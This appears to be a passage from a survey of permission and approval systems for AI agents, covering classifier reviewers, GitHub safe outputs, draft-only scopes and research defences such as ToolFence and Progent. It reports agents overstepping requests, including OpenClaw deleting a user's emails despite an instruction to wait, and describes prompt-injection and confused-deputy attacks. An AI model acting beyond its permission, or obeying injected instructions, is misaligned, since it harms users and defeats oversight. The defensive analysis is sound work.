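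The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At 200 prompts a day, a developer would spend most of the day past the 50-prompt mark, unless the work is split into several short sessions.

Developers at work probably do better than 13.6 per cent, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that a research vendor's test environment was harmless. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But developers' catch rate could be several times the testers' and still fall short of the classifier's 89 per cent.

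People seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from the fact that users ask for changes to a plan by declining it and continuing to plan. But a plan is also easier to judge than the latest in a long series of shell commands, because it appears once per task and is written in ordinary language.

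Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice is nearly the same as allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's users doing the same with Python.

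### Approval by a second model

Auto mode applies the user's rules first. It then allows read-only actions and edits in the project folder, and sends most other calls to the classifier. Anthropic described the classifier in March as working in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the same model reviews the call again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

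The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier's decision, and the contents of files and web pages because an attacker could have placed instructions there. As a result, the classifier often cannot tell where the agent got a name or a number. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

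Codex's reviewer judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary and some calls to outside apps. It can approve low- and medium-risk actions, needs evidence that the user authorised high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. In OpenAI's snapshot, it denied 7 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, so users were interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

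Both companies have published failure rates. The table also includes a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions.

| System and test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees (March) | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Claude Code, real actions that went beyond the request (March) | 52 | 17% missed |
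| Claude Code, synthetic attempts to send data out (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Codex, synthetic actions that went beyond the request (April) | Not stated | 9.7% missed |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands in the study with testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Claude Code, Apollo Research's attacks (August) | Not stated | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |

The 17 per cent is the most informative of these figures but also the least certain. It comes from real work in which the agent went too far while trying to help, as PocketOS's agent did. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it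 afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. The classifier has also changed since then. The August test used clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to judge than a helpful agent's excesses, so the drop from 17 to 11 per cent is not good evidence of improvement.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade each one for harm. In 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval, the agent took an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4 per cent. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work. If users follow that advice, mistakes in manual sessions will be more serious regardless of who approves the actions.

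In a separate test of prompt injection, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09 per cent in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, which could add little protection. The effect of a reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time under Full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

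Neither company presents its second model as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that Auto-review is not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Official advice and product defaults

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and to widen access in phases. Three months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans.

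The agencies' strongest argument is the familiar one for least privilege, that narrow access limits the damage. In one of their examples, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool gains all of the agent's permissions. Better approvals only make mistakes rarer, which is not enough if a single mistake would be unacceptable. If a classifier misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands, there is about an even chance that at least one of six independent attempts gets through.

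Granting access in phases lets an organisation learn about an agent while its mistakes can do little harm. Permission modes provide a ready-made sequence from read-only access upwards, but they don't specify when to move up. A hundred tasks without an incident are encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence they rule out only incident rates above about 3 per cent. They are also weak evidence of how the agent will behave in the next phase, when it can do things it could not do before.

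The companies base their case on how people respond to repeated interruptions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that users often face a choice between unrestricted access and constant requests for approval. Many choose unrestricted access, as shown by the quarter of sessions that start in bypass mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was leading its engineers to turn the checks off entirely, and the classifier has since blocked something in about a tenth of their sessions. For someone who would otherwise use bypass mode, a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement.

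Auto mode may be a step back for a careful reviewer, as Anthropic concedes. It also lets agents work longer, so they may attempt more dangerous commands. Anthropic says that teams and companies using it complete about 25 per cent more code changes. In the study, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so auto mode would lose its advantage only if it led agents to attempt about eight times as many. An increase that large seems unlikely for one person at one screen, but it is quite possible for a company that replaces a few supervised sessions with dozens running overnight.

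Treating access and approval as separate decisions resolves much of the disagreement. The agencies are mainly concerned with what an agent can access, while the companies' evidence is about who should check each call. An organisation can follow both by giving the agent a narrow sandbox with no production credentials, letting it work there without approval prompts, and reserving human review for plans and the few irreversible actions. Codex's default is fairly close to this. Auto mode without a sandbox is further from the agencies' advice, because the classifier is then often the only safeguard on the agent's use of everything the user can access. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

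## GitHub's agentic workflows and access limited to proposals and drafts

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent carries out its own plan, whereas GitHub Agentic Workflows leaves this to a separate program. GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, launched the product in 2026. It runs agents unattended to sort bug reports, fix documentation or write tests. The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs, where by default every program in a job shares the same secrets and can contact any server. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it should not, and would misuse even the channels it was allowed to use.

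### One issue, step by step

For example, a workflow might read error logs and report bugs. Its author writes the agent's instructions in a text file, and the file's header lists the changes the workflow may make, which GitHub calls safe outputs. In this case the only entry is "create-issue", which lets the workflow add an item, called an issue, to the project's list of bugs and requests. By default, it can create at most one new issue per run, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. The author can raise that limit, attach fixed labels or make the issue close automatically after a week.

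A compiler then translates the file into separate jobs with separate permissions. The first job runs the agent with a read-only token. The key for the language model stays outside the agent's container, in a proxy that forwards the agent's requests. The agent gets a tool for each output listed in the header, so in this workflow it can ask for a new issue but has no tool for closing one.

In an example from the working draft of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), an agent notices a memory leak and calls a tool for creating issues with a title, a description and two labels. The program that receives the call checks the request's format, adds the request as a line to a file, and returns "success", although no issue exists yet. After the agent finishes, a separate job downloads the file. This job has permission to write issues, and the agent cannot access its credentials.

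The writing job checks the requests in a fixed order. It checks their form again, counts the requests of each kind, and cleans suspicious content from the text. If the author has listed permitted websites, it removes links to any others. It then confirms that the issue is going to a permitted repository (a project's store of code and issues) and fills in references to other issues from the same run. It creates the issue only after these steps, and includes a link to the run that requested it.

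If the agent asks to create two issues, the job rejects both, whereas a malformed request is rejected without affecting the others. Rejecting both is cautious, because nobody can tell from the count which request an attacker caused. But an attacker who can provoke one extra request can then suppress a genuine bug report.

Before the writing job starts, a detection job looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes it as a second agent with no write permission, which can only pass or fail the output. If the output fails, the workflow stops before changing anything.

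A permission record has seven fields. The workflow's header covers the operation, the object and some of the conditions, and the permission expires when the run ends. The purpose appears only in the agent's instructions. An issue counts as one whether it reports a memory leak or advertises running shoes.

Nobody has to read the issue before it is posted. Propose-only access determines who can carry out an action. Here a program does so by applying fixed rules, whereas an employee judged the refund for the broken lamp. GitHub regards manual approval of everything as a bottleneck. Skipping approval is reasonable for issues, which a maintainer can close in seconds, but it would be a poor way to handle refunds. Workflow authors who want to check the proposed changes first can use staged mode, in which the writing job reports what it would have done and changes nothing.

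### Proposals and drafts

When an agent has draft-write access to code, its changes usually wait in a branch, a parallel version of the project, until a reviewer merges them into the main version. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can upload its changes directly to a branch, but it needs a write credential to do so. GitHub's permission to write a repository's contents is not limited to one branch, so a separate branch protection rule has to keep the agent out of the main version. The agent can also keep changing the branch during review.

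In Agentic Workflows, a proposal comes before the draft. The agent edits a copy of the code in its container and asks for a pull request, which is a request to merge a branch. The writing job creates the branch and opens the pull request, and a person decides whether to merge it. The reviewer can read the actual code even though the agent never holds the write credential. GitHub recommends this approach, but workflow authors can still configure direct write permissions.

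A proposal alone is enough when a few fields, such as an order number and an amount, can describe the whole action, but code and letters need a draft.

### Gmail has no scope for drafts alone

A service can enforce draft-write access only if it has a scope that allows drafting without sending. Google's list of Gmail scopes has none, although email seems ideal for this kind of access because every mail program already has a drafts folder. Google describes the gmail.compose scope as "Manage drafts and send emails", and according to its *Method* page for sending an existing draft, a token with that scope is enough to send it.

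Zhou and Zhang's survey of agent access control includes a condition that makes the problem precise. In simplified form, let P be the set of effects the user approved and E the set of effects that the credentials and checks actually allow. The restriction survives only if

E ⊆ P.

Suppose a user approves an agent only to create email drafts. The closest Gmail token also lets the agent change or delete drafts and send email. If the agent tried to send an email, Gmail would check the token correctly and send it, even though the user never agreed to that.

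An intermediary between the agent and Gmail therefore has to shrink E. It must keep the token where the agent can't read it, and accept only a short list of actions, not any request the agent composes. The list must exclude sending. It should probably also exclude changing a draft, or the agent could alter the text after the user has read it. Gmail sends a draft to everyone in its address fields, including blind copies, which a hurried reader may miss. The intermediary could refuse blind copies, or allow only people who are already in the conversation.

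Google runs such an intermediary, a Gmail server for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol. It requires gmail.compose and a scope for reading mail, but its nine tools include one for creating drafts and none for sending or editing them. The user reviews the draft and sends it from Gmail. This is real draft-write access as long as the agent can work only through the server. But the token still permits sending, so an agent that found a copy stored in the user's files, as PocketOS's agent found the Railway token, could call Gmail directly.

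Microsoft divides mail permissions differently. Its *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission lets an app create, read, change and delete mail in work and school accounts, but not send it. An agent limited to drafts by this permission can still delete everything in the mailbox.

### An instruction to ask first

In February 2026, an agent deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. She ran the agent, OpenClaw, on a Mac mini, and it had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote, "Nothing humbles you like telling your OpenClaw, 'Confirm before acting'". AI Incident Database's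 *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

Yue blamed the size of the main inbox. When a session grows longer than the model can handle at once, the software compresses the earlier part, and she said this compression lost the instruction to wait. She was not sure this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but might have missed something.

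Yue had instructed the agent only to propose actions, but its credential allowed deletion. The weeks on the test inbox could not reveal this difference, because an agent that follows such an instruction behaves the same as one that cannot delete. If her explanation is right, the test inbox was also too small to trigger the failure.

If the agent had held a read-only token, the mail service would have refused every deletion, even if the agent had lost the same instruction. Yue would still have had her list of suggestions. A separate program with permission to delete could then have removed the messages she ticked, preferably by moving them to a folder she could recover them from.

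### What an approval has to cover

If Yue had been asked to confirm, the value of her answer would have depended on how specific the question was. "Clean up the inbox?" leaves the choice of messages to the agent. A list of 200 messages with senders and dates describes the operation exactly, but she might not read it all. The program also has to act on the same list that the user approved. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that allows it to send mail to anyone. The mail service would then accept a message to Bob. They recommend showing the user the limits clearly and recording the approved version, so that later checks apply the same limits.

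The approver also has to be someone other than the proposer. GitHub's detection job meets this condition only in part. It runs separately from the first agent, but by default it uses the same AI engine with a different prompt, so text that misled the first agent may well mislead the detection job too. A workflow can also name Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant, as the reviewer of a pull request. If a developer writes the agent's instructions and then approves its pull request, no second person has considered the idea behind the change.

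Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, designed a protocol that ties an approval to one exact operation. The requester is normally the agent. The authorizer is usually a person with a trusted device, and the custodian is a program that holds the credential in encrypted form. Applied to the email to Alice, the protocol works like this:

1. The agent describes the operation o in a fixed format. The description names the kind of action, the credential, the recipient, who may carry the operation out, when the permission expires and how many times it applies. It also includes a hash of the email's text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
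2. The custodian issues a random value r, which works once and expires within minutes, and sends o and r to the user's device.
3. The device shows the user the operation. If the user approves, a security key or similar authenticator signs the value β = H(d ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is the hash function, d is a fixed label that keeps the signature from serving another purpose, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end.
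4. The device sends the custodian the signature, the operation and a key for decrypting the credential.
5. The custodian computes β again from the operation it has received and checks the signature. If it matches, the custodian decrypts the credential, sends the email and returns only the result to the agent.

If someone changes the recipient to Bob after the approval, H(o) changes, so β changes and the signature no longer matches. A copy of an old approval fails because the custodian has already used up that approval's r. Someone who steals the custodian's stored data can't use the credential, because the decryption key comes from the user's authenticator.

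One signature can cover a list of operations, such as 200 deletions. The user can also allow unlimited uses until the expiry date, an option Yu and colleagues intend for low-risk routines such as reading an inbox. Unlimited use is closer to what Zhou and Zhang call a grant than to an approval, since the user no longer considers each use.

The cryptography protects only what goes into o, the description of the operation. The device has to show every detail that matters, and both sides must encode the description identically. If two different operations produced the same encoding, one signature would cover both. Nothing outside o may affect the action. If o contained the recipient but not the hash of the text, the agent could get a harmless email approved and send a different one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Yu and colleagues prove six of the seven security properties they define.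 The seventh, keeping the credential secret from someone who can read the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. The protocol adds less than a millisecond to each call, not counting the user's reading time.

A valid signature shows that the authorizer approved the operation, but the approval may still have been unwise. Yu and colleagues also allow the authorizer to be another agent, so an organisation that wants a person to decide has to require human approval separately.

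### What proposals and drafts can still do

An output that passes every check can still contain private information. In July 2026 the security company Noma Labs posted a politely worded issue in a public repository that led a workflow agent to read a private repository and paste its contents into a public comment, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that the workflow was misconfigured. The mistake was giving the agent access to private code when anyone could write to it. GitHub's October specification blocks information from moving from private to public places unless an author opts out, and its strict mode rejects the opt-out.

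Drafts can leak in the same way if outsiders can see where they are held. A Gmail draft stays in the user's account until someone sends it, but a pull request in a public repository is visible to everyone as soon as the writing job opens it, and rejecting it does not undo the disclosure.

The program with write access can become a confused deputy, because it works on files that the agent has written. GitHub describes an attack in which the agent plants a folder whose settings name a different repository, and the program that holds the token then prepares changes from that folder. As a defence, the program first checks a list of folders that the compiler generated before the agent ran, and it checks that the destination is a permitted repository. GitHub says the attack can still redirect a permitted operation to another folder.

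Some outputs also start further work. A workflow's author can let an agent start other workflows, up to three per run by default, or assign an issue to Copilot, which then begins work with its own permissions. If every workflow may start three more, one run can lead to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further runs in four rounds without any run exceeding its limit. GitHub lists such cascades as a threat and relies on time limits, monitoring and quotas as well as the limit on each run. In many projects, even a new branch triggers automatic tests. These tests run the agent's code before anyone has reviewed it, so they should have no access to production credentials.

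Even when nothing leaks or starts by itself, an agent may produce plausible but unsuitable content within its limits, and GitHub accepts this as a remaining risk. The reviewer is then the main safeguard for a pull request. Testers in Anthropic's study missed most of the clearly dangerous commands, and a change that passes its tests but fixes the wrong problem is harder to notice than such a command.

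The number of drafts makes this worse, because an agent can produce them faster than people can read them. If a workflow runs daily and opens three pull requests each time, reviewing them at twenty minutes each takes an hour a day, and eight such workflows would take up a reviewer's whole working day. GitHub's limits apply to each run of each workflow, so they do not cap the total across workflows. A team would have to decide how many drafts its reviewers can read properly and limit its agents to that number.

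## Experiments that derive permissions from the task

Whoever writes a GitHub workflow lists the permitted changes before the agent runs, which is practical because the workflow does the same job every time. A general assistant gets different requests, and nobody can list in advance everything they will need. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comment on this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper preparing a NIST project on agents in companies. NIST asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and whether an agent's permissions could change while it works, for example when it gains access to new tools.

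Three research systems, Progent, MiniScope and ToolFence, try to derive permissions from each request. A fourth, AC4A, relies on someone else to choose the permissions but provides a finer-grained way to specify and enforce them.

### Five levels at which access can be narrowed

An operator can narrow an agent's access at five levels: the tool list, the call, the argument, the returned data and delegation. For an agent that pays bills, the tool list determines whether it has a payment tool. A rule about calls can allow a payment only after the agent has read the bill. A rule about arguments fixes who receives the money and how much. Limits on returned data keep the rest of the account history from the model, and limits on delegation determine how much of the agent's authority a sub-agent gets. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent in which a program limits the agent's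 authority before the agent reads any project files, and sub-agents can receive only authority within that limit.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common frameworks for building agents. The frameworks let developers control which tools an agent has, but by default they do not authorise each tool call.

### A payment under ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) illustrates the problem with that first level using a tool called send_money(recipient, amount). Suppose a user asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to BillPay. If the permission covers only the tool, the agent may send any sum to anyone. An instruction hidden in a web page could cause it to call send_money(Mallory, 100), and the check would pass because the agent is allowed to use that tool.

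ToolFence writes a contract before the agent reads any outside text. A separate language model receives only the user's request and a list of tools that the system's operator has reviewed. For this request it produces a permission for send_money with the recipient BillPay, the amount 100 and a budget of one use. An ordinary program then compares each proposed call send_money(r, a) with the contract, and allows it only if

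r = BillPay, a = 100 and n < 1,

where n is the number of payments already made or in progress. The call to Mallory fails the first condition. The budget is needed because a second call to send_money(BillPay, 100) has perfectly correct arguments, and ten such calls would cost the user 1,000 dollars. The program reserves the single use before it sends the payment. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the use stays reserved, so the agent cannot simply try again.

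Users often point to a document instead of naming the recipient, as in "pay the bill in this file". The contract then specifies which tool must supply the recipient, and the program accepts only a value that this tool returned during the current session. The program rejects an account number from a chat message even if the message leads the agent to use it. It checks where a value came from but not whether it is correct, so someone who can edit the bill can still redirect the money.

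A contract written this early will miss legitimate steps. An agent that has to send a certain file in reply to an email may first need to search a cloud drive for it. ToolFence refuses the unlisted call and sends a description of the missing permission to another isolated model. That model receives the tool, its effect and the required source of each argument, but not the values the agent wants to use. If it approves the permission, the agent has to propose the call again, and the program checks the actual values.

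Li and colleagues tested how much each check contributes, using 285 unauthorised calls and adding one check at a time.

| Checks in force | Unauthorised calls that still passed |
|---|---|
| Tool | 254 |
| Tool and source of arguments | 231 |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 118 |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 5 |

The researchers had added calls made at the wrong stage and repeated calls to the set themselves, so the table shows that each check stops a different kind of misuse, not how common each kind is. All five remaining calls came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The recipient came from the trusted source, so no check on origins could have caught these calls.

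### Changing the rules during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with tasks whose steps become clear only along the way. In one example, the user tells an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent needs to find one email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent also needs to read those emails and send a Slack message.

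Progent's policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow send_slack_msg when the recipient is alice". Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow one, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as results come in.

Letting a model rewrite the policy is risky once it has read outside text, so an ordinary program checks every change. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

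A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and someone has to approve it, even if P′ also removes other permissions.

In the example, adding the mail and Slack tools is an expansion. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, Progent restricts the recipient to that name without asking for approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com. If this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver reports an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

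Shi and colleagues prove that between approvals Progent's set of permitted calls can only shrink. The proof does not cover whether the first policy was right or whether an approval was wise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that hostile tool results may lead the update step to loosen them.

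### The smallest set of scopes for a plan

An agent that works with commercial services usually has to use the scopes those services offer. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the list of calls an agent plans to make and computes which scopes would cover them with the least excess.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call does not always give the fewest permissions for the whole plan. Suppose a plan contains calls a and b. One scope allows a and two other operations, a second allows b and two different ones, and a third allows a, b and two others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call selects the first two, which together allow six operations, while the third alone covers both calls and allows only four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route in the hierarchy of scopes.

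MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let x be 1 for each scope s that it selects and 0 for the others, let c be the number of operations a scope allows, and let Sᵢ be the scopes that allow call i. MiniScope minimises

Σₛ cₛ·xₛ, subject to Σ xₛ ≥ 1 over the scopes in Sᵢ, for every call i.

If the plan needs a scope the agent does not yet have, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse or allow it once, for the session or always. The agent never holds the user's real credentials. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an email about a film night contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which now requires full access to Gmail, so the user sees a permission request that makes no sense for answering an invitation.

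Counting operations is a crude measure of access, since it gives deleting a calendar the same weight as reading its time zone. It also ignores how much information a scope exposes. Google's scope for reading only public events allows more kinds of operation than the scope for reading all events, so MiniScope ranks the public one as broader. Others can adjust the measure, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the optimum is unique. If two sets of scopes tie for the lowest score and neither contains the other, the plan has no single "least privilege", and the choice between them has to rest on something other than the principle.

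MiniScope cannot narrow access further than the service's scopes do. Permission to send a Slack message, for example, typically allows a message to anyone in the workspace. The send_money tool had the same gap before ToolFence restricted the recipient. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and chose the coarser level because asking users to approve each recipient could tire them.

### Permissions for resources instead of tools

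An agent can often reach the same calendar through a programming interface and through a web page, and a rule for one does not apply to the other. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) therefore attaches permissions to the resource. An application describes its data as a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar. A permission specifies an action and a place in the tree, such as reading June 2026, and covers everything below that place.

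The application supplies a function that returns the permissions each call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted, one at a time, and allows the call only if no needed permission remains. If an agent with read access to June's calendar events requests July's, the July permission remains, so AC4A blocks the call and can show the user what was missing. The agent also can't add an event in June, because reading and creating are separate actions.

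AC4A applies the same permissions to a web page by covering parts of it before the agent sees the page. A rule that hides the booking button works no matter how the agent moves the mouse. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this on Outlook's calendar and the travel site Expedia. On Expedia, the agent could search for flights but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user granted that one booking, and it then needed another permission to read the credit card.

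Someone has to write and maintain the mapping from page elements to resources, which Sharma and Grossman consider the biggest practical limitation. Any element the mapping misses stays visible, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. If Outlook renames part of its page, an outdated mapping could expose the whole calendar without anyone noticing. AC4A also cannot yet express a limit such as "checkout under 200 dollars", and its permissions last until someone removes them. If a user grants write access to a date so that the agent can move a meeting, the agent can also delete everything else on that date later.

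### What the tests found

Progent and ToolFence both used AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 27 prompt injection attacks, such as a bill containing an instruction to send money elsewhere. Pairing each task with each attack in the same setting gives 629 cases. A program inspects the final state of the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attack. Both systems also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten more kinds of agent.

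| System | Tests and models | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Tasks completed without an attack, without and with the system | Legitimate calls refused | Extra time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo and ASB; GPT-4o | AgentDojo: 39.9% and 1.0%; ASB: 70.3% and 3.9% | Similar, shown only in charts | No separate figure | No timing; 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo need approval |
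| MiniScope | Synthetic requests for ten real applications; five models as rivals in choosing scopes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 1–6% more time; user confirms 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo; Qwen3-max | 21.2% and 0% | 66.3% and 64.3% | None of 227 in a separate test | 1.63 times as long |
| AC4A | Two case studies; GPT-5.4-mini | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not measured |

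The two results on AgentDojo are not directly comparable, because the models and the wording of the attacks differed. The models are also old. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, now more than two years old, and ToolFence's four models date from 2024 and 2025. Against Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, only 6.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Newer models may leave fewer attacks for such systems to prevent, though the 19 per cent success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol under Full access suggests that some are still quite vulnerable.

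Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every expansion, so Progent's main result, an attack success rate of 1.0 per cent, reflects how well the model wrote the policies and does not depend on the solver. The first policy alone cut the rate from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent, so most of the protection on these tasks came from rules the model wrote before it had read any outside text. This is an encouraging answer to NIST's question, but many AgentDojo requests have clearly defined goals, and Alice's to-do list is a better example of the hard case.

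No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. However, Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness, which most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts lacked. With Progent, the reviewer at least has few changes to approve, which should make it easier to stay attentive.

The evidence strongly supports checking the arguments of tool calls. Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with a simpler defence in which a model chooses the tool list before the task starts. With Qwen3-max, the simpler defence let 1.5 per cent of AgentDojo's attacks through, but the agent completed 48.3 per cent of ordinary tasks, against 66.3 per cent with no defence. The low attack rate partly reflects the benchmark, in which 524 of the 629 cases require a tool that the user's task does not. Another 85 reuse the task's own tools with different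 arguments, and the tool list did noticeably worse on those. Removing ToolFence's argument checks raised attack success on ASB from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent with Llama 3.3.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues tested a rigid contract by removing the reviewer that can add missing permissions. Under attack, the agent then completed 35.8 per cent of its tasks, compared with 44.3 per cent with the reviewer and 40.1 per cent with no defence. Attack success hardly changed, at 4.8 per cent, so the reviewer was worth having for these tasks.

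AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks, exposes ToolFence's weakness. The attacks are spread over several records, such as emails, calendar entries and search results, and each record makes the next step look like a normal part of the job. ToolFence reduced attack success with Qwen3-max from 76.3 to 29.4 per cent, the lowest of the defences tested. Li and colleagues found that the reviewer sometimes approved overly broad permissions because the attacker had made the malicious action look necessary. They also replayed fixed attacks tuned on a different model, so an attacker who could practise against ToolFence itself might do better.

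In MiniScope's experiments, language models did not choose scopes as well as MiniScope did. Commercial models found the best set for 70 to 83 per cent of requests, and open models for 20 to 34 per cent. GPT-5 came closest, but its choices allowed on average between 3 and 12 per cent more operations than MiniScope's. For requests that involved three applications, the agent took about 4.9 seconds without any permission system, 5.2 with MiniScope and 20.5 with GPT-5 choosing the scopes.

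Zhu and colleagues also applied their solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features but requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail. Scopes that allowed 32 operations would have been enough.

### Ambiguous requests, rival plans and mistaken policies

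Users rarely state the limits of a request. "Find a good flight" may or may not include buying it, and an agent told to find room in a calendar could make room by deleting a meeting. ToolFence cautiously instructs the model that writes the contract to permit a change only if words in the request match both the action and the object, so "book a flight" does not authorise a hotel reservation. The model quotes those words, and a program checks that they occur in the request. But "organise my trip to Salt Lake City" names neither a flight nor a hotel, and a literal reading would let the agent do very little.

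Alice's to-do list is a harder case still, because the user has deliberately told the agent to follow instructions written by someone else. An agent that ignored all instructions in emails could not do the task. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting such authority in advance but within limits. For example, a manager's task list could trigger only a fixed set of actions, which could include writing a summary but not making a bank transfer.

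Even a clear request can have several solutions that need different access. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent has to prepare a report. It could process approved records on the user's own system, or fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it asks for, so MiniScope would find nothing to remove, yet the first plan does the job with less disclosure. They propose choosing the plan and the permissions together. Let Πq(g) be the plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) the permissions plan π needs, and G those the agent already has. The agent should look for

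π ∈ Πq(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

and ask for more access only if it finds no such plan.

This helps when one plan needs strictly less access than another. If one plan requires the user's medical records on the user's own machine and the other sends less sensitive data to an outside company, neither needs strictly less access, and the choice depends on what the user minds more. The agent may also have to look around before it knows which plans exist. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising in stages, where the agent first gets limited access to explore and then separately requests anything its chosen plan still lacks. This seems the most workable reply to NIST, since nobody has to predict the agent's actions at deployment, only decide what it may look at before it has a plan.

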